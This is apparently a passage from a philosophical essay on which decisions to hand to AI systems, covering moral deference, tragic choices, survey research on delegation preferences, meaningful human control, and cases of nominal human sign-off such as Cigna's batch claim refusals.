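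Now suppose the rule did let an official waive it. The man writes to her, and she replies that rules are rules. Most of the responsibility is now hers, because she knew the facts and could have decided otherwise. The nurse would be in a similar position if he could see that the young woman was grey and sweating. Saying that the guidelines put her age group at low risk would be a weak defence. Deciding whether a rule fits a particular case is therefore an original decision, even if your job is to apply the rule.

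This makes it difficult to restrict machines to derivative decisions. A machine that never considers whether a rule fits the case will sometimes produce cruel results, but considering this already requires some moral judgement. Designers could have the machine pass morally unusual cases to a person, but it would first have to recognise them, and Sparrow's doubts about moral machines apply to that ability too. A letter from the claimant is a more dependable way to flag such a case, provided that he knows he can write one and that someone will read it.

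### Whether machines can make moral judgements

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines could never exercise moral judgement. They were writing about weapons, but their argument applies to any decision that calls for moral judgement. They reasoned that a machine could exercise such judgement only if someone could reduce it to a complete set of principles. McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, among others, think that nobody can, because what matters morally depends on the details of each situation.

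Danaher objected at the time that programmers might not need to write the principles down, because a machine could infer its own from many examples. Large language models mostly support his objection. Nobody programmed them with a complete moral code, yet they can discuss the stranded man's case in detail and would probably recognise that the rule was never meant for him. McDowell's view of rules, if right, counts against hand-written moral software, but not obviously against systems that learn.

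Researchers disagree about how well these systems reason. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a benchmark of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Models that discussed the dilemmas freely had covered only about 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write checklists, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a further comparison of 11 models, points listed only by a model outnumbered those listed only by a philosopher by more than two to one.

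The results for small models are a reason for some caution. An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 captured 86%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its free discussions scored only 53.5% against Gemini's 71.9%. If a small, fairly old model does this well, the test probably measures how thoroughly a system can list considerations, and a longer list has more chances to match. An official who listed everything relevant to the stranded man's case and still refused him would have shown knowledge without good judgement. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a checklist and organising a sound answer are different tasks, and they claim only partial support for the view that models can recommend a reasonable action.

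Other recent findings are less favourable. In one experiment that Zhu and Lazar review, incidental emotional details shifted models' moral verdicts by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the values a model expresses can depend heavily on the question's wording, and that the same model may answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. People are inconsistent too, but we can ask a person which of two answers she stands by and hold her to it afterwards. This is harder with a system that may take another view in the next conversation.

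Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which would still apply if models improved. They accept that a machine might do the right thing more often than a soldier, but say it would not be acting for the right reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either, and that a weapon incapable of acting for a wrong reason is preferable to troops who will only probably act for a right one. A claimant could make a similar argument for software over an official who may dislike her accent, although software trained on such officials' decisions might repeat their refusals even though it feels no dislike.

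Semler takes the stricter view that delegating moral decisions to AI is wrong even when its outputs are accurate, because it turns what should be moral actions into mere behaviours. Like Susienka's argument about respect for the person judged, this explains what could be missing from a correct refusal, but it doesn't show that the loss always matters most. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are more moderate, since they accept that much better results could outweigh their objection.

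### Relying on someone else's moral verdict

A person who keeps a moral decision but simply adopts a machine's verdict seems to act foolishly, while someone who relies on an app for arithmetic or a mechanic for car trouble does not. Sparrow illustrates the difference with three stories. In the first, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. In the other two stories, Brian uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles takes a mechanic's word about a noise in his engine.

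Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but any remorse Adam later feels will be about his own decision, whatever the app advised. Advice on such matters also carries more weight when it comes from someone who has lived through something similar and stands behind what they say. Sparrow thinks machines don't have the kind of life that would give their words this weight.

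Philosophers discuss the same contrast, as it arises when people rely on each other's judgement, under the name of moral deference. Sarah McGrath described it as a puzzle in 2009. If there are moral truths and some people know more of them than others, believing those people should be as sensible as believing a doctor. Yet it would be odd for someone to say that eating meat is wrong, that she has no idea why, and that she believes it because a friend told her. Alison Hills argued in the same year that such a person may have knowledge but lacks moral understanding, which involves being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. A patient can recover without understanding the diagnosis, but someone who does the right thing only because another person said it was right has not acted for the reasons that make it right, and so deserves less credit.

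David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014. He argued that if I am unsure what to do and you are more likely to be right, I run a greater risk of wronging someone by relying on my own judgement than by deferring to yours. Moral understanding is valuable, but I shouldn't pursue it at the expense of the people I might wrong.

Suppose an official makes 1,000 decisions about whether to waive a rule and gets 100 wrong, while an adviser would get 60 wrong. If they disagree in 120 cases, the adviser is right in 80 and the official in 40. An official who always trusts herself therefore makes 40 more mistakes than one who always defers. Other people bear the consequences of those mistakes, which is a lot to ask of them for the sake of her moral development.

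Enoch's argument seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to Adam too, since four other lives depend on his choice. Adam looks bad partly because he sleeps soundly. He could have followed the app because it was probably right and still lain awake. But Enoch's argument depends on knowing who is more reliable, and McGrath has pointed out that we lack an independent way to check a moral expert's record. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but anyone who checks the adviser's 1,000 verdicts has to use moral judgement.

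An official also owes the claimant reasons for her decision, whereas nobody expects a patient to justify a diagnosis to someone else. If she merely defers, she can offer only the adviser's track record, which is no more use to the claimant than a score. Instead, whenever she and the adviser disagree, she could review the case, study the adviser's reasons and decide which she accepts. She could then explain every decision, and she would make fewer mistakes than by deferring if she chose correctly in more than 80 of the 120 disputed cases.

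### Tragic choices

All of this assumes that it is good for a person to be responsible for the decision, but Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that sometimes it isn't. In a tragic choice, obligations conflict and someone has to sacrifice one of them. Whoever chooses is left with what philosophers call a moral remainder. For example, a doctor who has time to save only one of two patients has a duty to both. She may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has failed the patient she didn't save.

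Danaher defends the view that such choices exist against two objections. The first is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both. A consequentialist might add that she should save whoever stands to gain more years of healthy life, and that nothing is left to regret. Danaher answers with Bernard Williams's comparison between conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. If I discover that I was married on a Saturday, I stop believing it was a Friday. If I choose a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York, I may still want New York. Williams thought moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. Following Lisa Tessman, Danaher adds that we have many values with no common scale and that one person can't replace another. He also thinks a weaker claim would be enough for his argument, because being unsure how to rank the values can burden people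 almost as much.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. Illusionism means convincing ourselves that the choice isn't tragic, as people do when they worry about the climate but keep flying. It spares us distress and prevents paralysis, but it rewards ignorance and may collapse when the facts become hard to ignore. Delegation means having someone else choose. Two farmers who can't agree on a fair division of a field can ask an arbitrator, who may also be better placed to judge. But delegation may only shift the burden, as when moderators look at traumatic material so that other social media users don't have to. Like Susienka, Danaher worries that people who always delegate will forget how to judge. Responsibilisation, as Danaher calls it, means making the choice ourselves and living with it. It develops moral character, but it can cause great distress and encourages others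 to look for scapegoats.

He argues that delegating to machines is less harmful than delegating to people because, as far as we know, machines do not suffer. We get the full benefit only if we accept a responsibility gap and stop trying to trace the outcome back to a person. He limits this argument to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and take account of the values in conflict.

Drawing lots would also spare people the choice, and it doesn't require a sophisticated machine. Danaher supports lotteries when the claims are evenly balanced, as among sailors on a sinking raft. But when a decision involves many considerations of unequal weight, such as dividing a budget between hospitals, he wants a system that weighs them.

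Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who hand such a budget to a machine remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is troubling, and that nobody should bear responsibility for a tragic outcome. The second reply goes too far. It would be unfair to blame a doctor who could save only one of two patients, but we can still expect her to explain how she chose.

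Delegation could also help people disown choices they should answer for. Danaher cites the charge that Facebook used the complexity of its algorithms to avoid blame after they enabled anti-Semitic advertising. He proposes that institutions openly discuss whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and that a social insurance fund compensate any victims. Open discussion is sensible but might not be enough, because the people who run an institution have an interest in calling its choices tragic. A shortage of ventilators seems unavoidable to the doctor on duty, but it may be the result of a budget that someone could have set differently.

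Software may even make the burden heavier. A judge deciding bail or parole can leave the compromise between kinds of fairness vague, but someone programming a risk score has to specify which kind matters most, because no score can satisfy every definition at once. Danaher accepts this, but says designers can also hide how a system balances competing values, and that this may sometimes be better. This is the least convincing part of his case, because he wants us to delegate only to systems that take proper account of those values, and we can hardly confirm that a system does so if its designers have hidden how it weighs them.

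In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Atay Kozlovski (2023) starts from similar cases and draws almost the opposite conclusion. Like the philosopher Ruth Chang, he thinks two options can be unequal even though neither is better. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better option, and often it doesn't. For example, a hospital may be unable to say whether it should favour the patients who are worst off or those who would benefit most, and making each treatment slightly more effective for the second group may not settle the question. Kozlovski thinks there is no right answer for a machine to find in such cases. People have to commit themselves to one option, and by doing so they settle what kind of society they are, or in private life what kind of person.

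Kozlovski's point is stronger for policies, and Danaher's is stronger for individual patients. The public, or a committee that answers to it, can commit to helping the worst off first. Software or a lottery can then apply the policy, so that no doctor has to choose between two people in front of her. The committee would feel some of the burden, but it would choose in advance, without knowing the patients' names. Someone on the ward would still need the power to step in if the policy produced a result as perverse as the one in the stranded man's case.

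Danaher's own account of tragedy also leaves a task for a person. If the obligation to the second patient remains after the choice, it remains even when a machine makes the choice. Someone has to tell that patient's family what happened and why, and the family will probably want to hear it from a person who knows the policy and is prepared to defend it.

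## Tasks that matter partly because of who does them

A bereaved family may want a person to explain the hospital's decision, but probably doesn't mind whether that person is a doctor or a senior nurse. Other tasks belong to one particular person. A neighbour can't write the condolence letter that a man owes his friend, however well she writes. People also like to make some choices themselves, even when someone else would choose better and a mistake would hurt only them.

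### Scanlon's three reasons for wanting a choice

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon gives three reasons why people want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. The instrumental reason is that choosing for ourselves tends to get us what we want. His example is a restaurant, where a diner usually does better if she orders for herself. But this depends on the circumstances, and if she is drunk or has never eaten the cuisine before, she may do better to let a friend order.

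The representative reason is that we want some outcomes to express our own feelings, tastes or judgement. Scanlon would want to choose an anniversary present for his wife himself, even if someone else could find something she would like more. The present is supposed to show what he feels about her, and it can't do that unless the choice is attributable to him.

The symbolic reason applies to choices that people normally make for themselves. Denying one person such a choice marks him as incompetent or inferior. A man of 30 whose parents still choose his clothes can object even if they have excellent taste.

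A machine that predicts our wishes better than we do weakens the instrumental reason for making our own choices. But the machine's choice still wouldn't express a husband's feelings, and the man of 30 would be just as humiliated.

These reasons apply to the person whose life or relationships the choice concerns. In the benefit case, they support the claimant's agency but not the official's, because he is not supposed to express his own tastes in deciding her claim.

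### A tariff, a meal, a gift and a career

The choice of a phone tariff matters almost entirely because of the result. Software that reads a customer's old bills can compare hundreds of tariffs and will usually find a cheaper one than she would, and few people choose a tariff to express themselves. But the symbolic value of a choice seems to depend heavily on who loses it, so it can matter even for a tariff. If a phone company let everyone choose except customers over 75, who needed a relative's approval, a capable woman of 80 could fairly resent this even if her son picked a better deal. She would have less to resent if the company automatically gave every customer the cheapest tariff, since it would not be treating her as less competent than anyone else.

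Someone ordering dinner mostly wants to enjoy it, and she knows what she feels like eating better than the waiter does. An app with a ten-year record of her meals might predict what she would enjoy even better than she can, and on an ordinary night she could let it order without losing much. Choosing the meal herself matters more if she is cooking for guests or keeping a religious fast, because the meal then expresses her hospitality or her faith.

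For the anniversary present, the representative reason outweighs the instrumental one. If software chose, bought and posted the present, Scanlon's wife might like the object more but value it less. Software that only suggested ten presents would reduce its value less, provided he thought about them and had his own reason for picking one. But the type of task doesn't determine how much each reason weighs. Couples who circulate a wedding list, for example, would rather get the saucepans they want than find out what each guest would have chosen.

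All three reasons apply strongly to choosing a career. Suppose that 80% of people who followed a system's advice were satisfied with their work ten years later, compared with 60% of those who chose without it. That is a good reason to consult the system, but most adults would still refuse to let it assign them a job. The satisfaction rate might fall if people had to take the jobs they were given, since they may be satisfied partly because they chose. Work also takes up much of a person's life and often forms part of how they describe themselves. Unlike with the phone tariff, assigning jobs to everyone would not remove the insult, because whoever ran the system would be treating the whole population as unfit to run their own lives.

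### Achievement

Doing something can also matter because it is hard. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argue that machines may leave people with fewer achievements. A valuable result counts as a person's achievement only if it came from their effort and skill, and not mainly from luck. They present the achievement gap as the reverse of a responsibility gap, because something good happens and nobody has earned the credit for it.

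A radiologist who uses her years of training to spot a faint tumour has achieved something. If software marks the tumour and she confirms it, the patient benefits just as much, but she has less to be proud of. She may still be fully responsible for the diagnosis, because she examined the image and could have rejected the mark. Keeping a person responsible for a result therefore won't necessarily preserve her achievement or keep her work meaningful.

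One reply is that tools have always taken over the hard part of people's work. Calculators took over much of engineers' arithmetic, for example, and engineers moved on to more difficult problems. This reply is fair when the person still has other hard work to do. It is weaker when the person only supervises a system that rarely makes mistakes, because supervising it may be difficult only in being dull.

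Achievement is a good reason to keep a task mainly when the person doing it bears the consequences of doing it worse. Patients have no reason to accept more missed tumours for the sake of a doctor's pride. A marathon runner, by contrast, could cover the distance faster in a taxi, but her choice to run harms nobody. A student's essay is similar, because the teacher doesn't need the essay and the student is supposed to learn by writing it.

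### Apologies and condolences

Some acts addressed to another person depend on who performs them. A colleague can deliver a surgeon's apology, but she can't apologise in his place, because the patient wants the surgeon himself to acknowledge what he did. A spokeswoman can apologise for the hospital because she speaks on its behalf, and the patient may want both apologies. Certain legal acts, such as giving evidence under oath, also can't be done by a stand-in.

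How much of a message the sender has to compose is less clear. People have long sent printed sympathy cards with verses by someone they never met, and few recipients feel cheated. The sender remembered, chose a card and usually added a line. A condolence can evidently be sincere in borrowed words, so it might also be sincere in words written by software. If the widower's friend had software write his letter and gave it no thought, the problem would be the lack of thought rather than the use of software.

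*The Machine Speaks*, an essay about letting conversational AI speak for us, stresses the importance of effort to relationships. Effort can be evidence of care, because a man who spends an evening on a letter probably cares about the person who will read it. A graceful letter is much weaker evidence once anyone can produce one in ten seconds. Effort can also be part of what the sender gives. Many people would think a man had let down a widowed friend by having software write his condolence letter, even if the friend never found out. If effort were only evidence, the friend would have lost nothing. *The illusion of empathy* (2025) describes authenticity as a match between what someone feels and what they express, and notes that people expect it in messages about health crises and major life events. By that definition, a message from a sender who felt nothing would be inauthentic even if he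 wrote every word.

People do judge those who use AI to write such messages. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, ran five preregistered studies with 3,649 British participants. They asked how people see someone who uses AI for various tasks, including social ones such as writing wedding vows and personal messages. Participants judged users far more harshly for the social tasks than for writing code or organising a schedule. The representative reason implies this difference, since nobody expects a schedule to express a feeling. But the studies measured how onlookers judge the sender, which may differ from how a grieving friend would feel about a particular letter.

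Knowing or suspecting that a machine helped may also matter more than the help itself. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some members of 219 pairs access to suggested replies while they exchanged messages. Using the suggestions improved how partners saw each other, although people viewed the use of AI negatively. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which people received AI suggestions while they replied to someone seeking emotional support. Their replies increased in empathy more than a control group's did, especially among people who had struggled to express it at first. Someone who cares about a grieving friend but can't find the words may therefore write a better condolence letter with help, but the help becomes a problem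 when he uses it to avoid thinking about his friend.

### What people would hand over in everyday life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and gave each participant one randomly chosen scenario from each area. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do, from none (0) to all of it (4), assuming the system could do the whole task.

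| Area of life | Average amount people wanted AI to do (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The low score for mental health fits the idea that some tasks lose their point when someone else does them. One scenario was keeping a journal to process one's feelings, which a machine can hardly do for someone. In 31.8% of the answers about mental health, people wanted AI to do nothing. People were divided on personal finance, wanting no AI in 18.7% of answers and wanting it to do everything in 17.0%, so any single arrangement would suit many of them badly.

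People chose to hand over the whole task in a quarter of their answers about communication, more than in any other area. The five scenarios were drafting messages and emails, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service, and none was specifically about an apology or a condolence. The result shows that people are happy not to wait on hold, but it is little evidence about whether they want to speak for themselves in more personal messages. Similarly, the learning scenarios included making flashcards and finding instructions for a hobby, which leave people to do much of the learning themselves.

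Wheeler and colleagues also found that trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of these answers, after adjusting for the other factors they had measured. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a 0.47-point increase in how much of the task people wanted AI to do. People also wanted more automation if they expected to save money. Both findings fit the instrumental reason.

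People who worried more that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation, by 0.08 points for each point of worry, but this association was much weaker than the one for trust. On these figures, the most worried people would want AI to do about 0.3 points less than the least worried would, while people with complete trust would want it to do about 1.9 points more than people with none. The worry could be about losing self-expression, achievement or simply fun.

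A task's effect on identity did not independently predict how much people wanted to delegate, but this finding leaves the representative reason more or less untested. The question was how much the results of the task affected a person's "long-term well-being or identity". The results of a medical diagnosis greatly affect a patient's well-being, and that may make her want the most accurate system available. Scanlon's husband, by contrast, cares about having chosen the present himself, whatever the results.

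When people described how they would like the AI to work, many wanted it to carry out the task while they kept some control. One person was happy for an AI to find an appointment but wanted to approve it before the AI confirmed it. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. Their figures give moderate support for this preference. About 26% of the answers asked the AI both to assist and to act independently, but only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule. Some of the other respondents may have taken that right for granted.

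### What workers want to keep

Paid work is different because the result usually belongs to someone else. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they did on computers. On average, workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason, given in 69% of the responses open to automation, was to free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1% of tasks, and one who welcomed help with workflow added "No content creation". This reluctance might come from a wish to express themselves or achieve something, or from a fear of losing income. Across all the tasks, workers were somewhat less keen to automate those they enjoyed and those where they feared losing their jobs.

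Shao and colleagues also introduced a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

- H1: the AI agent does the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

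H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. The workers' ratings matched those of 52 AI experts on 26.9% of tasks. Workers thought more human involvement was necessary than the experts did on 47.5% of tasks, and less on the remaining quarter or so.

Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration would be needed "to complete this task effectively", so the answers concern performance and don't show that workers value their agency for its own sake. A worker who thinks AI makes a lot of mistakes will choose a high level even if she would love to be rid of the task. The experts may simply have had more confidence in the technology, and ratings from early 2025 are out of date. The scale also measures involvement rather than individual agency as defined here, since someone can spend all day feeding documents to an agent without ever influencing its decisions.

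The workers' spoken comments also suggest that performance was the main worry. When asked how they envisioned using AI, 28% expressed some fear or negative feeling. Of those, 45% distrusted AI's accuracy or reliability, and 16.3% (under 5% of all the workers) mentioned its lack of human qualities. More might have mentioned human qualities if asked about them directly.

### Occupations that people would close to machines

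A better way to separate these motives is to tell people that the machine performs well. Friis and Riley (2025) did this in *Performance or Principle*, using an American survey that covered 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 adults each rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was then and again for AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people.

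The public supported automating 30% of occupations with existing AI and 58% with better, cheaper AI. For most occupations, then, resistance seems to be practical and fades when people believe that the AI works. But people still opposed automating 12% of occupations because they found it morally repugnant. The remaining 30% or so are presumably jobs that people would rather not automate, but not because they find it morally repugnant.

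On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. Clergy and therapists speak to a particular person who has come to them, often in distress. Athletes, who scored 5.52, illustrate the role of achievement, since a machine that runs faster than any person has not made sprinters pointless. Administrative law judges and similar adjudicators scored 5.62. In the United States, such judges hear appeals from people refused disability benefits, so the public seems to agree that a claimant should be able to take her case to a person.

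Scanlon's three reasons don't quite explain these results. His reasons concern the value of making one's own choice, but parents and parishioners want someone else to do the work and care who it is. The adjudicators' score fits Susienka's idea of respect better than anything in Scanlon.

Each occupation received only about 25 ratings on average, so small differences between scores mean little. People rated whole occupations rather than individual tasks, and a childcare worker's job includes filling in registers and cleaning toys. It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to outperform a priest. Someone who thinks that only a human can hear a confession may have rejected the assumption that the machine performs better, instead of deciding that performance doesn't matter.

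Friis and Riley's findings also differ from those quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026). In that research, most American opponents of AI said they would not change their views even if it proved safe and beneficial. Attitudes to AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions were also correlated, as if people had one moral stance on all of them. The two sets of findings are compatible, because one covers committed opponents and the other the general public. People who say that nothing would change their minds may also be wrong about that, since Friis and Riley's participants often changed their ratings within a single survey.

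### A proxy for decisions at the end of life

Some patients lose the ability to make treatment decisions that ought to be theirs. In advance care planning, people say beforehand what treatment they would want if this happened, but a relative often still has to speak for them. According to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), such proxies get the patient's wishes wrong in about a third of cases. Sim and colleagues built an AI agent to act as a proxy and had 15 people aged 41 to 68 try to train it. They entered their values and goals, then considered five scenarios in which their heart might stop. In each scenario, they decided whether they would want resuscitation and then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons.

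Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons. The agent matched their original choice in 56 cases, or about 75%. The individual decisions that Sim and colleagues published show that a rule of resuscitating everyone in the two scenarios with the best outlook and nobody in the other three would have matched 53 of the original choices. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but the comparison suggests that the agent needed little knowledge of the individual to do as well as it did.

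In the nine changes of mind, the agent may have helped people discover what they wanted. One participant said that she didn't know how to speak for herself and that the agent gave her words for what she felt. But the agent may also have talked people into something else, which would be a serious fault in a proxy, whose decisions are supposed to express the patient's wishes without shaping them.

Agreeing with the agent did not always make people willing to let it decide. One man agreed with it in four of the five scenarios but still said that ending life support was too painful a decision for a bot to make. Another participant trusted the agent because she had trained it, but wanted a human witness because the process felt cold with only the two of them. Others would have preferred the agent to their relatives, who might want them kept alive no matter what. A widow knew that resuscitation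 often fails, but chose it in four of the five scenarios, partly so that her children would know someone had tried. A proxy that considered only her own medical interests would have missed that reason.

The study shows that one person may at the same time want a machine to record her wishes, a relative to be spared the decision, and a doctor to take responsibility for it. Because it had 15 participants and used imaginary scenarios, it can't show how common any of these attitudes is.

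### What preferences can show

The instrumental reason gets the most support from this research, since trust, savings and better performance all go with a greater willingness to delegate. Artists' reluctance and how people judge those who outsource personal messages give some support to the representative reason. The symbolic reason is almost untested, because it concerns being denied a choice that others have, and researchers who ask people what they would like to delegate are offering them that choice. The nearest evidence is a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Wheeler and colleagues, in which a majority of American adults wanted more control over how AI enters their lives.

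Workers' stated desire for automation was also a poor guide to their use of AI. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with records of how people used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. Perhaps the chatbot couldn't yet do what those workers wanted, or their employers didn't let them use it.

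Preferences can also shift with experience. Passengers were once uneasy in lifts without an attendant, but few people miss attendants now. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. Familiarity may have reassured them, or people who liked the idea may have tried it first. Of those surveyed, 62% described their attitude towards AI as positive or very positive, so the general public might be warier.

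If a preference for a person fades with familiarity, it may have rested on a mistake about how well the machine worked, or people may have grown used to a loss. If nobody wrote their own condolence letters any more, few people would expect such a letter, and few would say in a survey that they minded. That wouldn't show that the letters had been worthless. It would help to know whether people changed their minds because they had learned something, such as the machine's error rate, or only because the old practice had become rare.

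How much a preference should count also depends on whose life the task affects. Someone who wants to cook his own dinner or plan his own career hardly needs to justify it further. For an apology, the recipient's preference matters at least as much as the sender's, but surveys of people who want help with their messages don't measure it. For a decision about someone's rights, public opinion is even weaker evidence. A majority that was happy to automate disability claims might include very few people who would ever make one. Deferring to public sympathies could also widen existing inequalities. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people want to protect from AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many white workers.

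The benefits agency could learn more by letting claimants choose, for example, between a decision by software tomorrow and one by an official in six weeks. It would have to tell them how often each makes mistakes and make sure that no one lost money by waiting. Even a claimant who picked the software would have a say in how the agency treated her, unlike the woman with the spinal condition.

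## When a person's involvement amounts to responsibility

Offering a claimant an official's decision in six weeks is worthwhile only if the official will consider her claim himself. If he just opens the software's summary, sees "refuse" and clicks to confirm, she has waited six weeks for the software's decision, issued in his name.

### What an official needs

To be substantively responsible for a decision, an official must be able to weigh the reasons, decide otherwise and answer for the result. Their ability to do so depends largely on arrangements that other people make.

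To weigh the reasons in a disability claim, the person deciding it needs the file as well as the software's score. They also need to know where the software tends to go wrong. If it reads only hospital records, for example, they should look for evidence from the claimant's physiotherapist. They don't need to know how the software works inside, any more than a doctor needs to know how to build a scanner.

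The official also needs time. If he handles 40 claims in an eight-hour day, he has 12 minutes for each, which may be plenty for two pages of evidence but far too little for two hundred. The average matters less than whether he can spend an hour on a difficult claim without getting into trouble for falling behind.

A person can decide otherwise only if the system accepts a different result and colleagues will act on it. Formal power isn't enough. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which tends to belong to whoever has the information. A manager who approves whatever her better-informed staff propose has only formal authority.

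Officials also have to be able to overrule the software without being penalized. If agreeing with it takes one click and disagreeing takes a two-page justification and a meeting with a supervisor, every disagreement is penalized. Managers have some reason to ask for justifications, since officials can overrule software out of prejudice, but they could instead ask for a short explanation of every refusal, whatever the software recommended.

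Finally, to answer for the decision months later, he needs a note of his reasons written at the time. Otherwise he may invent plausible reasons when someone asks, without realising it.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in arguments about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more precise sense in 2018. *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out their two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and its possible effects. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason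 if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

Suppose a small benefits agency inherits software trained on 200,000 decisions by careful officials. Adding a surgeon's letter saying that the claimant can't sit for more than ten minutes turns a refusal into a grant, while changing her postcode has no effect, so the software does well on tracking. But it fails the tracing condition, because the supplier has closed, the staff who tested the software have left, and nobody still involved knows which cases it handles badly. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as saying that such a system is not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be.

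The agency could correct this without changing the program. The head of department and an engineer could test the software, learn its limits and accept it as fit for the job. It would then meet both conditions, but still no official would have considered a particular woman's claim. Meaningful human control is therefore a good standard for a class of decisions, but it does not guarantee that anyone is substantively responsible for the individual decisions.

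Baum and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, which take long series of small actions. In their main example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles her correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose most of the agent's benefit, but a periodic review of its general behaviour might come too late to prevent harm. They suggest that she first give the agent rules, values and conditions for when to consult her, then revise these after inspecting what it did. She would be answerable for its actions even if she were not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

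This seems right about her answerability for the arrangement. Like the head of the benefits department, though, she can explain the system but not a decision by the agent to turn away a student in distress.

### Signing without judging

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how Cigna, a large American health insurer, refused certain claims. Software checked whether the test or treatment on each claim was on Cigna's list of those appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor could reject the claim in a batch with many others, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of about 1.2 seconds on each.

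Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that the system helped it pay doctors faster. This reasonably answers a worry about high stakes, but it doesn't justify the signatures. A doctor's name on a refusal suggests that a doctor thought the test unnecessary, and nobody can form an opinion about a patient's treatment in 1.2 seconds. If comparing codes doesn't require a doctor, Cigna could state in the letter that software refused the claim.

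A person's involvement in a decision can be nominal even without sophisticated software. In 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the American mortgage lender GMAC, became known as a "robo-signer" after he testified that he signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking most of what they said. At that rate he had about a minute for each, even if he did nothing else at work. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each bombing target suggested by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

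A few seconds can be enough for an expert with a simple case, so speed proves that a person's involvement was nominal only when they could not have read anything relevant. Rarely disagreeing with a machine is weaker evidence. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. It listed lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors among the reasons. Those reasons suggest that the clerks' involvement was nominal, but the low rate alone does not show it. If 2% of the program's results were wrong, a clerk who changed 1% might have caught half of the mistakes or none of them.

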